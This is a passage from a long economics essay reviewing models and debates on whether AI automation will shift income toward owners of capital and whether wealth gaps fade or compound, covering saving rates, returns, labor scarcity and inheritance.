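The ratio between fortunes grows without limit, although the Gini coefficient can never exceed one. In this example, a large owner starts with 27 times as much as one of the other ninety. At a 10 percent return, the ratio reaches about 175 after a century and more than 1,100 after two centuries. In the past, the large owners' saving would have slowed this divergence by lowering the return on capital and raising wages, from which the other ninety could save.

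People who save more than others for any reason, and keep doing so, will eventually be among the richest, so the spiral can occur even if rich people don't save more to begin with. But the differences in saving must last, and it is far from certain that they do across generations.

Unequal returns have the same effect. If everyone saved 80 percent of their income, but large fortunes earned 10 percent and small ones 8 percent, the large ones would grow by 8 percent a year and the small ones by 6.4 percent. Trammell and Patel expect such a gap because some of the fastest-growing investments, such as stakes in young private firms, are open only to large investors. They accept that AI could narrow the gap, for instance by making it easier to pool small savings, but think the gap is unlikely to disappear.

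In *Uneven Growth*, households hit by a wealth shock rebuild their wealth from their wages, which they couldn't do in an economy without significant wages. Suppose capital earns 20 percent after depreciation. With a discount rate of 4 percent and the other settings from *Uneven Growth*, surviving fortunes grow by 8 percent a year, while shocks destroy 4.5 percent of all wealth each year. Total wealth keeps growing, but after a century the one household in 90 that has avoided a shock owns nearly everything. After two centuries, only about one household in 8,000 does. This happens even if everyone saves the same fraction and earns the same return, so bad luck alone could concentrate wealth unless it mainly struck the largest fortunes.

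Today, new entrepreneurs displace some old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems start the new companies, because the systems will belong to people who already own capital.

They expect a similar change between countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods that made their underused workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, this advantage disappears, and each country's income per person depends roughly on how much capital per person it had at the start. Countries with valuable natural resources might still catch up somewhat, but those resources earn only about 5 percent of global income.

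### Whether automation can finance itself

Growth driven by capital requires somebody to keep saving. If most savers are workers, automation could reduce the income that pays for it.

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) models an economy in which people live for two periods. When young, they do unskilled work and invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills. When old, they live off those investments and spend everything. Machines then suddenly become ten times as efficient at unskilled work, and the young workers' wage falls from 5.10 to 2.53. They save half as much as a result, so the next generation begins with fewer machines and fewer skills, which pushes wages down further. The generation that is old when the machines improve gains a lot, but every later generation is worse off than if the improvement had never happened.

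*Robots*, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), reaches a similar result because better robots draw investment away from the equipment that workers use, as happens at first in Berg and colleagues' model. If a third of the income from traditional production goes to the owners of that equipment, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29 percent, and saving falls by the same proportion. Savers also earn a higher return, but in this example that makes up for the lower wage only if people save more than half their pay. *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, warns of smart machines that "undermine their customer base".

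In these models, young people's saving pays for all investment, while the owners of capital are retired and save nothing. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, allow owners to save and ask when their saving becomes sufficient. They treat AI systems and robots as "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can build and own like other capital. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which

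saving from the income of capital and artificial labor ≥ investment needed to continue automation

The required investment includes replacing worn-out equipment and extending automation to more tasks. Suppose output is 100, the required investment is 20, and owners save 30 percent of their income. If owners receive 40 percent of all income, they save 12, and workers must save the other 8. If owners receive 70 percent, they save 21, which covers the full investment. In this example, owners can finance automation without workers' savings once they receive two thirds of all income.

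The same arithmetic explains the disagreement with Sachs and colleagues. If owners save nothing, income from automation never funds more automation, however large the owners' share of income becomes. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off capital currently save a larger fraction of their income than those who live mainly off wages. That makes Edhan and Hellman's case more realistic than one in which every owner is a retiree spending down savings. Sachs and colleagues also find, in the most detailed version of their model, that better robots reduce well-being only up to a threshold, beyond which the economy may grow indefinitely.

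Automation can bring breakaway closer by raising total output or by shifting income toward owners. The shift alone may be enough. If a poor AI system replaces better workers, output might fall from 100 to 95 while the owners' share rises from 70 to 75 percent. Owners who save 30 percent of their income would then save 21.4 instead of 21, so their savings could keep funding automation even as it made the economy poorer. But breakaway may not last. If the next tasks are harder to automate and the required investment rises to 23, owners would need 77 percent of an output of 100 to fund it.

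Workers do not necessarily lose when automation starts to finance itself. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial labor always increases the owners' saving, but it reduces total labor income only if people and artificial labor are close enough substitutes. If physical capital receives 40 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution between the two must exceed 2.5 for labor income to fall. Many jobs can also survive extensive automation. If each job has five core tasks and machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, about 41 percent of jobs still include at least one task that needs a person.

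Edhan and Hellman assign a saving rate to each kind of income and do not track who owns the capital. Their model therefore supports one part of Trammell and Patel's argument, that accumulation can continue without workers' savings. It gives no evidence that a shrinking group of owners would receive the proceeds.

### A self-sustaining economy that stops growing

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes another economy in which owners' saving sustains a large stock of AI capital. In the model, workers spend all their wages and capitalists own everything. As capitalists get richer, they want to save more, so they accept a lower return.

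Suppose capitalists require a return of 4 percent when their wealth is 25 and 2.5 percent when it is 100. AI capital pays a steady 3.5 percent as long as there is more work for it to take over. At a wealth of 25, that is less than they require, so they let their capital shrink, but at 100 it is more than they require, so they keep investing. Under Caballero's formula, the threshold is a wealth of about 43. An economy that starts below it returns to a low-capital steady state, even though a high-capital one is also possible.

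A temporary burst of optimism can push the economy past the threshold. If investors overestimate the returns on AI, they pay more for capital and build more of it. Prices fall when the expected profits fail to appear. If the economy has crossed the threshold by then, owners still find it worthwhile to maintain and add to their capital; otherwise, the capital stock shrinks to its old level. An AI boom could therefore shift income toward owners permanently, even if investors were wrong about its profits.

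Wages never fall below their starting level in this model, because investment in AI goes together with investment in conventional equipment that workers use. In the high-capital steady state, wages are higher than at the start and labor's share of income is lower. The numbers in Caballero's simulations are only illustrative, so they do not measure how close the present economy is to the threshold.

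Inequality persists in this model but does not grow forever. Shortages of data, power and other infrastructure limit how much AI capital firms can use. Once firms reach that limit, each further unit of capital earns less, until capitalists stop adding to the stock. A higher limit would raise the level at which accumulation stops. Accumulation could continue indefinitely, as in Trammell and Patel's account, only if there were no such limit.

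## Whether scarce labor or another limit stops the process

In Caballero's model, owners stop adding AI capital when data, power and other infrastructure run short. Trammell and Patel expect no such shortage, so in their account the capital share keeps rising toward 100 percent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that a rising capital share can level off. He finds it plausible that AI will make labor easier to replace and that capital's share will climb, perhaps to 70 or 80 percent. Wages become negligible only if the share approaches 100 percent, which requires much stronger assumptions.

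### What a capital share of 100 percent requires

Albrecht goes too far in thinking that labor would be worthless, however much capital there was, under perfect substitution, where people have no advantage over machines in any task. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, machines and people are interchangeable, yet the wage stays constant, and labor's share of income shrinks only because owners keep accumulating capital.

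The other way is for capital to grow without end while labor keeps some value. Savers add capital only if its return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. If the return drops below that total, accumulation stops, however much capital there already is. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year and that savers might want another 3 percent, so capital would have to return more than 33 percent a year forever.

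Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income, its return before depreciation is 60 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2. With that elasticity, the capital share rises in the same proportion as the return falls. Owners add capital until the return has dropped to 33 percent, and the capital share is then

40% × (60 ÷ 33) = 73%

Labor keeps 27 percent of income. With these numbers, the return levels off at 40 percent of its starting value, so it would have to start above 82.5 percent for accumulation never to stop.

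Albrecht calls the zero-labor outcome a "knife-edge" and reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind reached basically the same conclusion. The term fits perfect substitution, which is one exact value of the elasticity. It doesn't fit the condition on returns, which may be hard to meet but holds for any return above the hurdle.

### Obsolescence and cheaper machines

Most of the 30 percent comes from obsolescence. A chip might physically wear out at 5 percent a year, but it loses value much faster than that because next year's chip is better or cheaper. Albrecht sees a tension in Trammell and Patel's argument, since the rapid progress that lets machines replace people also raises the return investors need.

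But the same progress lets each dollar of saving buy more. A machine might cost $100,000 and lose 5 percent of its value a year to wear and another 25 percent to obsolescence. If its buyer also requires a 3 percent return for waiting, the machine must earn $33,000 in the first year. A year later an equally good machine costs $75,000 and must earn $24,750. After ten years the price is about $5,600 and the required earnings, still 33 percent of the price, are about $1,900, which is 94 percent less than for the first machine.

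Suppose the elasticity is above one and a machine's earnings level off at $10,000. Investors would hold back at first, but after five years they would gain by adding machines without limit. If progress stopped, machines would no longer become obsolete, so the hurdle would be 8 percent. In the earlier example, a starting return above 20 percent would then be enough for investors to keep adding machines indefinitely.

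Albrecht allows in a footnote that robots building robots could remove the costs of installing and adjusting equipment, but he assumes that at best a dollar of saving becomes a dollar's worth of capital at a fixed price. Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) points out that capital goods have already become significantly cheaper relative to consumption goods in recent decades. So obsolescence can delay accumulation and hurt owners of older chips, but it probably can't stop accumulation by itself. A scarce material that kept machines from getting cheaper would be a more serious obstacle.

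### Estimates from the past

None of this helps owners if capital and labor are gross complements, as most past estimates suggest. Trammell and Patel cite the review of 2,419 estimates, which covers studies from 1961 to 2017. They also cite research on firms and industries, such as Oberfield and Raval (2021), which finds that the return on capital falls quickly as capital becomes more plentiful.

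Most innovations save labor, which also suggests that labor has been the scarce input. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots did identical work, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers, so inventors would concentrate on saving capital.

These estimates describe how firms respond to prices when the set of tasks machines can do is fixed, but AI expands that set. In *Data-Driven Automation*, capital and labor need not be gross substitutes at any moment during the transition, yet the economy eventually behaves as if they were perfect substitutes because machines learn one task after another. An economist who measured an elasticity below one for years could therefore be badly wrong about the long run.

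The paper also describes when automation stays incomplete. Doing a task generates data, which make machines better at it. If more data help a lot and customers switch easily between tasks, capital crowds into the tasks with the most data and the others may never catch up. This happens when

elasticity between tasks > 1 ÷ η

where η (eta) measures how strongly data raise a machine's productivity. If quadrupling the data doubles productivity, η is 0.5 and the threshold is an elasticity of 2. Below the threshold, demand for the neglected tasks stays strong, machines gather data on those too, and the economy approaches full automation. Above it, people keep some tasks and their wages grow without limit.

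This protection disappears when data from one task can help automate another. If chains of related tasks link every task to every other, full automation follows whatever the elasticity. AI systems that learn many kinds of work are closer to this case than machines built for one purpose. Even with such links, the last stage is slow unless capital also accumulates. For example, people's share of tasks might fall from 10 percent after 10 years to 5 percent after 40 and 2.5 percent after 160.

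### Work that only people can do

A single essential task may be enough to protect labor's share. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that machines can do all cognitive work but that some physical work still needs people. If spending on physical work is always a fifth of the total, labor's share never falls below a fifth, however much compute the economy has.

However, labor's fixed one-fifth share depends on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is exactly one. If the elasticity is lower, spending shifts toward the scarce physical work and labor's share rises toward 100 percent, while a higher elasticity makes the share fall toward zero. Labor also keeps its share only if robots can never do the physical work. If they become able to do it in twenty years, the loss is only postponed.

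*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will instead be human checking of what AI systems produce. If firms deploy AI agents faster than people can verify their work, it argues, the economy will fill with output that looks useful but isn't. The paper presents this as an answer to Restrepo, but he assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including checking. The two sides therefore disagree about what AI will be able to do, and the economics on both sides could be right.

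The economist Garett Jones takes the scarcity of labor to its extreme in two thought experiments quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). In the first, capital and labor remain near-perfect complements "as long as the economy is for humans", and an astronomical increase in capital shrinks capital's share of income to zero. In the second, AI in effect replicates people, and capital becomes so abundant that it is free, like air. The post treats both as a reductio, not as predictions. The second also conflicts with the hurdle in Albrecht's argument, because savers would stop building machines long before the return reached zero.

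Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, work out how essential human tasks would affect inequality. In their model, production needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. Capital and instructions are gross complements.

| Scenario | Labor's share in the long run | AI software's share | Inequality |
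|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | Settles above zero | Falls to zero | Rises, then returns toward its old level |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | Settles above zero | Falls to zero | Rises for longer, then returns toward its old level |
| AI fully automates all essential tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Rises toward the inequality of capital ownership |

Under partial automation, displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people. As AI becomes abundant, these tasks limit production and take a growing share of spending, so AI owners' income shrinks relative to everyone else's. This argument applies the transition objection to inequality, and it depends on people keeping some essential work.

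Under full automation, hardware replaces labor as the scarce input. Owners can copy software onto every available chip at once, so software stops being scarce, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots. During the transition, inequality may rise above its eventual level, because ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of capital.

Growiec and colleagues' prediction that inequality would return to its old level under partial automation depends on a strong assumption. They hold inequality within each kind of income constant, so physical capital is distributed the same way after the AI boom as before it. But people who earned high incomes from AI during the boom could have used them to buy buildings, chips and company shares. If they did, inequality would stay higher than the model predicts even after AI software had lost its value.

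### Wages when compute can do everything

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income depends on how much of the world's total computing power is human, so comparing brains with computers gives a sense of how far the economy is from full automation. Restrepo puts the peak capacity of all computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers.

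Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match that of human brains, and labor's share could then be at most half. That would take 44 to 62 years at the average pace from 1980 to 2007, when capacity rose a thousandfold. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI doubles every six months, and at that pace it would take 8 to 11 years. Another seven doublings would bring labor's share below 1 percent. The comparison is crude, since a machine may need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job, but it shows that labor's share could remain substantial for only a few years or for decades after AI can do all work.

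Restrepo finds that average wages end no lower than before AI, because workers could produce as much without it as they did before. Suppose each person in an economy without AI produces 100. If AI pushed the average wage down to 90, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI and still produce 100 each. Competition therefore keeps the average at 100 or above.

People in such a zone would need land, energy and minerals, though, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if other resources are scarce. The total of wages and rents still can't fall, but wages alone can, which would hurt workers who own no land. For example, if wages were 80 and rents 20 before AI, they could become 60 and 50.

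Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, add that his comparison begins with an economy that has no automation, so moving from today's partial automation to full automation might still hurt workers. Such a loss occurs in Restrepo's own model, where pay for a skill includes a premium as long as some essential part of the work still needs people. If progress in algorithms determines the pace of automation, the premium disappears when AI learns the last essential task, and the wage drops to the cost of the compute that could do the same work.

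Comparative advantage is a common argument for optimism about these wages, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* describes a tool Krier built to illustrate it. Forethought accepts the argument for wages but uses an analogy to explain why it doesn't protect labor's share of income. Italians earn more than they would alone in the world, but everyone else together earns far more than they do. Similarly, if robots greatly outnumber people, the robots' owners can collect nearly all income even though trade still benefits every worker.

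### Demand for human service

Even if machines can do every task, some people may still want a human to do it. A concert needs human performers if audiences care that the performers are human. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for the absence of a human. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a superior AI doctor because it was not a person. His argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sports.

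In the Forethought essay, Trammell begins by showing how powerful even a mild preference for people could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human service only one. Each person can buy one unit of service, because there is only about one worker per customer, but machines can keep producing more goods.

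| Machine-made goods per person | Value of slightly more goods, per unit | Value of slightly more service, per unit | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Customers eventually have so many goods that another one is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on each other's labor. Standard growth models tend to leave this out because they fix the price of capital goods relative to consumption goods. Under that assumption, labor keeps its share of income only if it remains essential for building machines. In Trammell's example, labor ends up with almost all income even though machines build machines without human help.

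He still expects labor's share to fall toward zero in the long run, mainly because, as he told Patel, machines also create new kinds of goods. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though its maker could limit supply to whatever amount was most profitable. Competitors invented other drinks, and machines might similarly invent alternatives to human performances.

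Consumers' limited time also constrains demand for human service. Most people would turn down a free ticket to a bad film because they have better ways to spend the evening. As machine-made entertainment improves, people give up more enjoyment when they spend an evening on anything else, so human service could lose customers even if it were free.

Some wants may also be unlimited. A rich person who wants to live longer, win a war or fund good causes can always use more capital, so machine-made goods need not lose their value as they do in the table. One such person who keeps accumulating capital could in principle drive capital's share of income to 100 percent.

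American data offer some support for the argument about new goods. Trammell cites a study by Hubmer (2023) in which richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, and capital goods become cheaper relative to consumption goods. Both trends should have protected labor's share, but it fell anyway because new technology created more uses for capital.

The analogy with soda is weaker. Labor is not a single product, and people can invent new services to sell to each other. Trammell himself notes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better. But arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent. Demand for human services would have to grow enormously to replace the income people now earn from other work. If a few stars earned most of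 the money, a high labor share would do little for anyone else.

Money spent on human service also tends to return to the owners of machines. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a transcript of Patel's conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one speaker describes people who serve each other but also buy machine-made goods. A barista might spend most of her wage on such goods, whereas machines that supply other machines don't buy coffee. The human part of the economy would not necessarily shrink, since the machines' owners may want her coffee. Its size depends on how much they consume and how much they reinvest.

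### Land, energy and compute

Natural resources, unlike people, are useful for building machines whatever customers prefer. Albrecht gives land as an example of something that could lower the return on capital as machines multiply, and Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals, space and energy.

A shortage of land or minerals could well stop capital from growing forever, but it would not return income to workers. Suppose 60 percent of income goes to the owners of machines, 10 percent to the owners of land and minerals, and 30 percent to workers. If robots then replace people and land becomes scarce, those shares might become 55, 40 and 5 percent. Capital has stopped accumulating and its share has fallen slightly, yet people who own neither machines nor land are far worse off relative to those who do. Scarce labor is therefore the only limit in this debate that directly raises the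 income of ordinary workers.

Natural resources currently earn little, with mining making up 1.2 percent of US output, but this is weak evidence about an automated economy. The price of a fixed resource can rise steeply once everything used with it becomes plentiful, though people might find substitutes, as they did when they moved from coal to oil, gas and solar power.

Compute may be harder to expand than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that processor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. However, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

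Cost can hold back automation even where machines can already do the work. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can perform will remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Restrepo puts the eventual ceiling on the world's compute at about 10⁵⁴ operations a second. If that is even roughly right, physical limits are too distant to protect labor's share of income, although slow progress toward them could protect it for a long time.

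### When full automation might arrive

Forecasts differ by more than 70 years. The Forethought essay cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for the full automation of labor was soon after 2100. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but rapid progress in mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks that automating their research would then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

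The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the same question later that month. According to Patel's summary of their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI to control robots well enough by 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he does not expect physical work to protect workers from automation for long.

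Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters reconsidered their dates that November, but many remained skeptical. One reader told Patel that daily use of AI at work gave no sign of such progress. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he has himself long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

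People disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. AI that matches every expert could still lack the robots, chips and power to do everyone's work. Normal Tech's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that restructuring work around AI takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss a more demanding milestone, AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Their question is close to the one that matters for capital's share of income, because such a system would be capital that can reproduce without labor.

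The date of full automation also affects whether wages have time to recover. In Berg and colleagues' base case with partial automation, investment takes 27 years to bring wages back to their starting level. If such a recovery began today, full automation around 2040 would interrupt it about halfway through. If full automation arrived after 2100, several generations could live in an economy where labor was still scarce, and their wages could rise even as a larger share of income went to capital.

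## Whether differences in wealth fade or compound

If labor stops being scarce and capital earns most income, the distribution of income in a generation or two will depend on who owns the capital then. Today's owners and their heirs may lose it, as some very rich families have, or their share may grow.

Wealth turnover, the movement of families into and out of the top, can be high without wealth becoming any less concentrated. Suppose one family in a hundred owns most of the wealth, and a different family replaces it every 30 years. Wealth stays just as concentrated, and about 96 of the hundred families never reach the top over a century.

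### How fortunes disperse

*There Will Be No Permanent Underclass*, a post on the personal finance blog Of Dollars And Data, argues that an AI elite would not last because no elite ever has. Its example is Cornelius Vanderbilt, who started out poor and became the richest man in the world. When 120 of his descendants met for a reunion in 1973, none was a millionaire. Other industries had overtaken the railroads of Vanderbilt's time. The post adds that talent, intelligence and temperament drift back toward the average over the generations, so a descendant will eventually lose the money.

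One family's decline is weak evidence about how long fortunes usually last. The post also concludes that there will be no permanent underclass "because there is no permanent elite", which doesn't follow. In the model by Moll and colleagues, inequality stays high even though random shocks keep ending fortunes.

Full automation would also change how families lose money. Trammell and Patel expect AI systems to make investment decisions, so that everyone with the same budget for advice eventually gets equally good advice. An untalented heir could then no longer lose the family's fortune through bad investments, but could still spend it. Spending it down becomes harder as returns rise. A family with $10 billion has to spend more than $300 million a year to shrink its fortune if capital earns 3 percent, and more than $1 billion a year if it earns 10 percent.

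It also matters who receives the money the heir spends. When labor gets 60 percent of income, roughly $60 million of every $100 million spent goes to workers. If labor's share has fallen to 5 percent, workers get about $5 million and the rest goes to the owners of the machines that made what the heir bought, so the spending still uses up the heir's fortune but mostly adds to other fortunes.

Falling asset prices could also disperse wealth. Trammell and Patel note that share prices could fall even while companies pay higher dividends. Someone who owns 1 percent of a company still owns 1 percent after its price halves, so a crash changes the distribution only if the rich hold a larger share of their wealth in the assets that fell, or have borrowed to buy them. Both are true in the United States. Moll and colleagues estimate that the richest Americans hold $1.30 of business capital for each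 dollar of their own wealth, so a 20 percent fall in the value of that capital would cost them 26 percent of their wealth.

### How a gap compounds

Suppose one family earns 10 percent a year on its wealth and saves 90 percent of that income, while another earns 8 percent and saves half. Neither has wages. The first fortune grows by 9 percent a year and the second by 4 percent, so the ratio of the first to the second grows by about 4.8 percent a year (1.09 ÷ 1.04).

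| What differs between the families | Growth of the two fortunes | Ratio doubles in | Ratio grows tenfold in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and returns | 9% and 4% | 15 years | 49 years |
| Saving only (both earn 10%) | 9% and 5% | 19 years | 62 years |
| Returns only (both save 90%) | 9% and 7.2% | 42 years | 138 years |

The same arithmetic indicates roughly how much dispersal would stop the divergence. Over a 30-year generation, the ratio between the two fortunes roughly quadruples. If the second family divides its wealth between two children, the first would have to divide its wealth among about eight to offset that growth. An heir who spent 90 percent of the larger fortune would set the first family's lead back 49 years. A crash that cost the first family 26 percent and the second nothing would set it back only about six.

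Ordinary inheritance and ordinary crashes are too weak to offset a gap of this size, but one reckless heir in every generation would more than offset it. The example also assumes that the gap is permanent. If the two families swapped habits every generation, neither would stay ahead for long.

### Whether the rich save more

*Do the Rich Really Save More?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares the wealth of American households in 2022 with their lifetime earnings. Households that save more, or earn better returns on their savings, end up with a higher ratio of wealth to earnings. Only the top tenth or fifth of lifetime earners have consistently higher ratios. Counting the value of Social Security benefits raises the ratios mainly in the bottom half. Excluding gains on assets that people have not yet sold, the ratio is still higher in the top tenth but flat across most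 of the distribution. The evidence therefore fits a gap in saving between top earners and everyone else better than a steady rise in saving with income.

Christophe Van Langenhove finds that a common method of measuring saving exaggerates how much it differs between rich and poor. The method compares the same slice of the wealth distribution at two dates, even though some of the people in it have changed. In data that follow the same American families over time, wealthier families save much more than others relative to their labor income, but about the same or only moderately more relative to their wealth.

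Whether fortunes diverge depends on how much people save relative to their wealth, because that is the rate at which their wealth grows. Van Langenhove's result counts against compounding in an economy where people save out of wages, but it may not hold if those wages disappear. For example, a household with $50,000 in wealth and a $50,000 wage that saves $2,500 a year is saving only about 5 percent of its income, but its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The wealth of a household that lives off $10 million, earns 5 percent on it and saves half of that income grows by only 2.5 percent. If the poorer household lost its wage and still saved 5 percent of its income, which would now be just the $2,500 it earns on its wealth, it would save $125 a year. Its wealth would then grow by 0.25 percent a year, a tenth as fast as the rich household's. People without wages might save a larger fraction of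 their income, but they would also have much less left after paying for necessities.

Van Langenhove also finds that capital gains make up more than 80 percent of the saving of the wealthiest tenth, so most of their saving consists of keeping assets that have risen in value. The saving gap is therefore less secure than the two-family example suggests, since a long fall in asset prices would remove much of it. Differences in returns may also matter more than the example implies, because rich people's saving depends so much on what their assets earn.

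### Whether the rich earn higher returns

Differences in pay are too small to explain the largest fortunes. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2019) point out that a model relying on pay alone may have to assume that top earners make 400 to 600 times as much as the median earner. In the data, the top 0.25 percent make at most 34 times as much. Models match the actual distribution of wealth much more closely if some people earn higher returns on their wealth than others for years and partly pass this advantage on to their children.

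Wossnig's simulation of an automating economy includes such differences, with a spread based on work by Fagereng and colleagues. Wealth concentration in the simulation is very sensitive to the size of that spread.

| Spread of returns between households (standard deviation) | Top 1 percent's share of wealth | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12% | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 24% | 0.63 |
| 7 points | 39% | 0.75 |

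Wealth settles at a stable distribution in all three cases, partly because a household's advantage fades. Each year the household keeps 92 percent of the previous year's advantage, so half is gone after about eight years. An advantage that starts at 2 percentage points adds up to 25 points over all future years, making the household's fortune about 28 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. If the 2-point advantage were permanent, that percentage gap would keep growing without limit.

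The simulation also assumes that capital and labor are gross complements, so people still earn wages. About 2 percent of owners die each period, and large fortunes in effect end with them. Wossnig's result shows that unequal returns can coexist with inequality that persists without reinforcing itself, but it is weak evidence about an economy where heirs receive whole fortunes and nobody earns a significant wage.

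Whether differences in wealth fade or compound depends a good deal on why some investors earn higher returns than others. An advantage from luck or skill is likely to fade within a person's lifetime or with the next generation, while one from the size of a fortune lasts as long as the fortune does. If AI takes over investing, skill will matter less and size may matter more. Trammell and Patel note that managing ten times as much money may not take ten times as much advice, so a large investor can buy better advice for the same fraction of wealth.

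Large investors also have better access to private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explains its technology in enough detail to reassure them may let others copy it. Large investors can pay experts to examine the firm in private, so they will pay more for the shares than small investors who can't afford to do this.

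Extreme inequality could reinforce this. Companies accept the costs of a stock market listing because it lets them raise money from many more people. If a few investors held nearly all the wealth, access to everyone else's savings would hardly be worth those costs.

The rise from 8 to 19 percent shows that private ownership has become more common, but it doesn't show that investors in private companies earn higher returns. The figure covers all closely held companies, few of which are fast-growing AI start-ups. More than 80 percent of corporate capital is still in public companies, some of which own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. AI could also make intangible assets easier to value, which would help small investors. A lasting gap in returns that favors the rich is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the top tenth save more.

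### Turnover without founders

The best reason to expect new fortunes to overtake today's is that new fortunes have overtaken old ones in the past. Much economic growth comes from small firms that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones. Investors need the founders and early employees of these firms, and pay for their work and ideas with shares. If founders and staff keep 40 percent of a start-up that becomes worth $10 billion, $4 billion goes to people who may have begun with little capital.

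Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would close this route, because investors whose AI systems start and run the company could keep the whole $10 billion.

Vanderbilt's story supports this argument better than it supports the blog post that tells it. He started without a fortune and made one, and his descendants lost it. With automation, rich families could still lose their fortunes, but people who start without one would no longer be able to rise and replace them.

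This is a strong reply to arguments based on past turnover, but it applies only once AI can do a founder's whole job. Until then, a person with a good idea who can build a product with AI instead of fifty employees needs less money from investors and can keep more of the company. Wealth turnover might therefore rise for some years before it falls, and a high rate during those years would be weak evidence about later turnover.

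Trammell and Patel suggest that people with little capital who want to catch up should take unusually large risks, although they will probably go bust. The Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a risky investment, helps explain why they probably will. It maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means the growth rate an investor can expect over a long series of bets. Suppose an investment gains 60 percent or loses 40 percent each year with equal probability, and uninvested money earns nothing.

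| Fraction of wealth invested each year | After one good and one bad year, wealth is multiplied by | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (the Kelly rule) | 1.25 × 0.83 = 1.04 | 2% |
| 100% | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 | −2% |

Investors who stake everything have a higher average result because a few extraordinarily lucky ones pull up the average, but most lose money in the long run. If everyone has the same opportunities and saves the same fraction, people who invest roughly according to the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

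Trammell and Patel's argument therefore does not imply that today's rich as a group will keep their position. Many of them would fall behind the few who save the most, take the right amount of risk and pass on those habits. Someone who is merely well off today might have descendants who are poor by comparison, even if nobody takes anything from the family.

A reader commenting on the essay doubts that even the most careful human owners would keep their capital. The reader argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will understand better than people do, so the human share of wealth may fall to roughly zero. Today's elite would lose its wealth, but the poor would not benefit. This could happen only if AI systems were able to own property or control it for themselves, and Trammell and Patel assume that they do neither.

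### Heirs, trusts and the young

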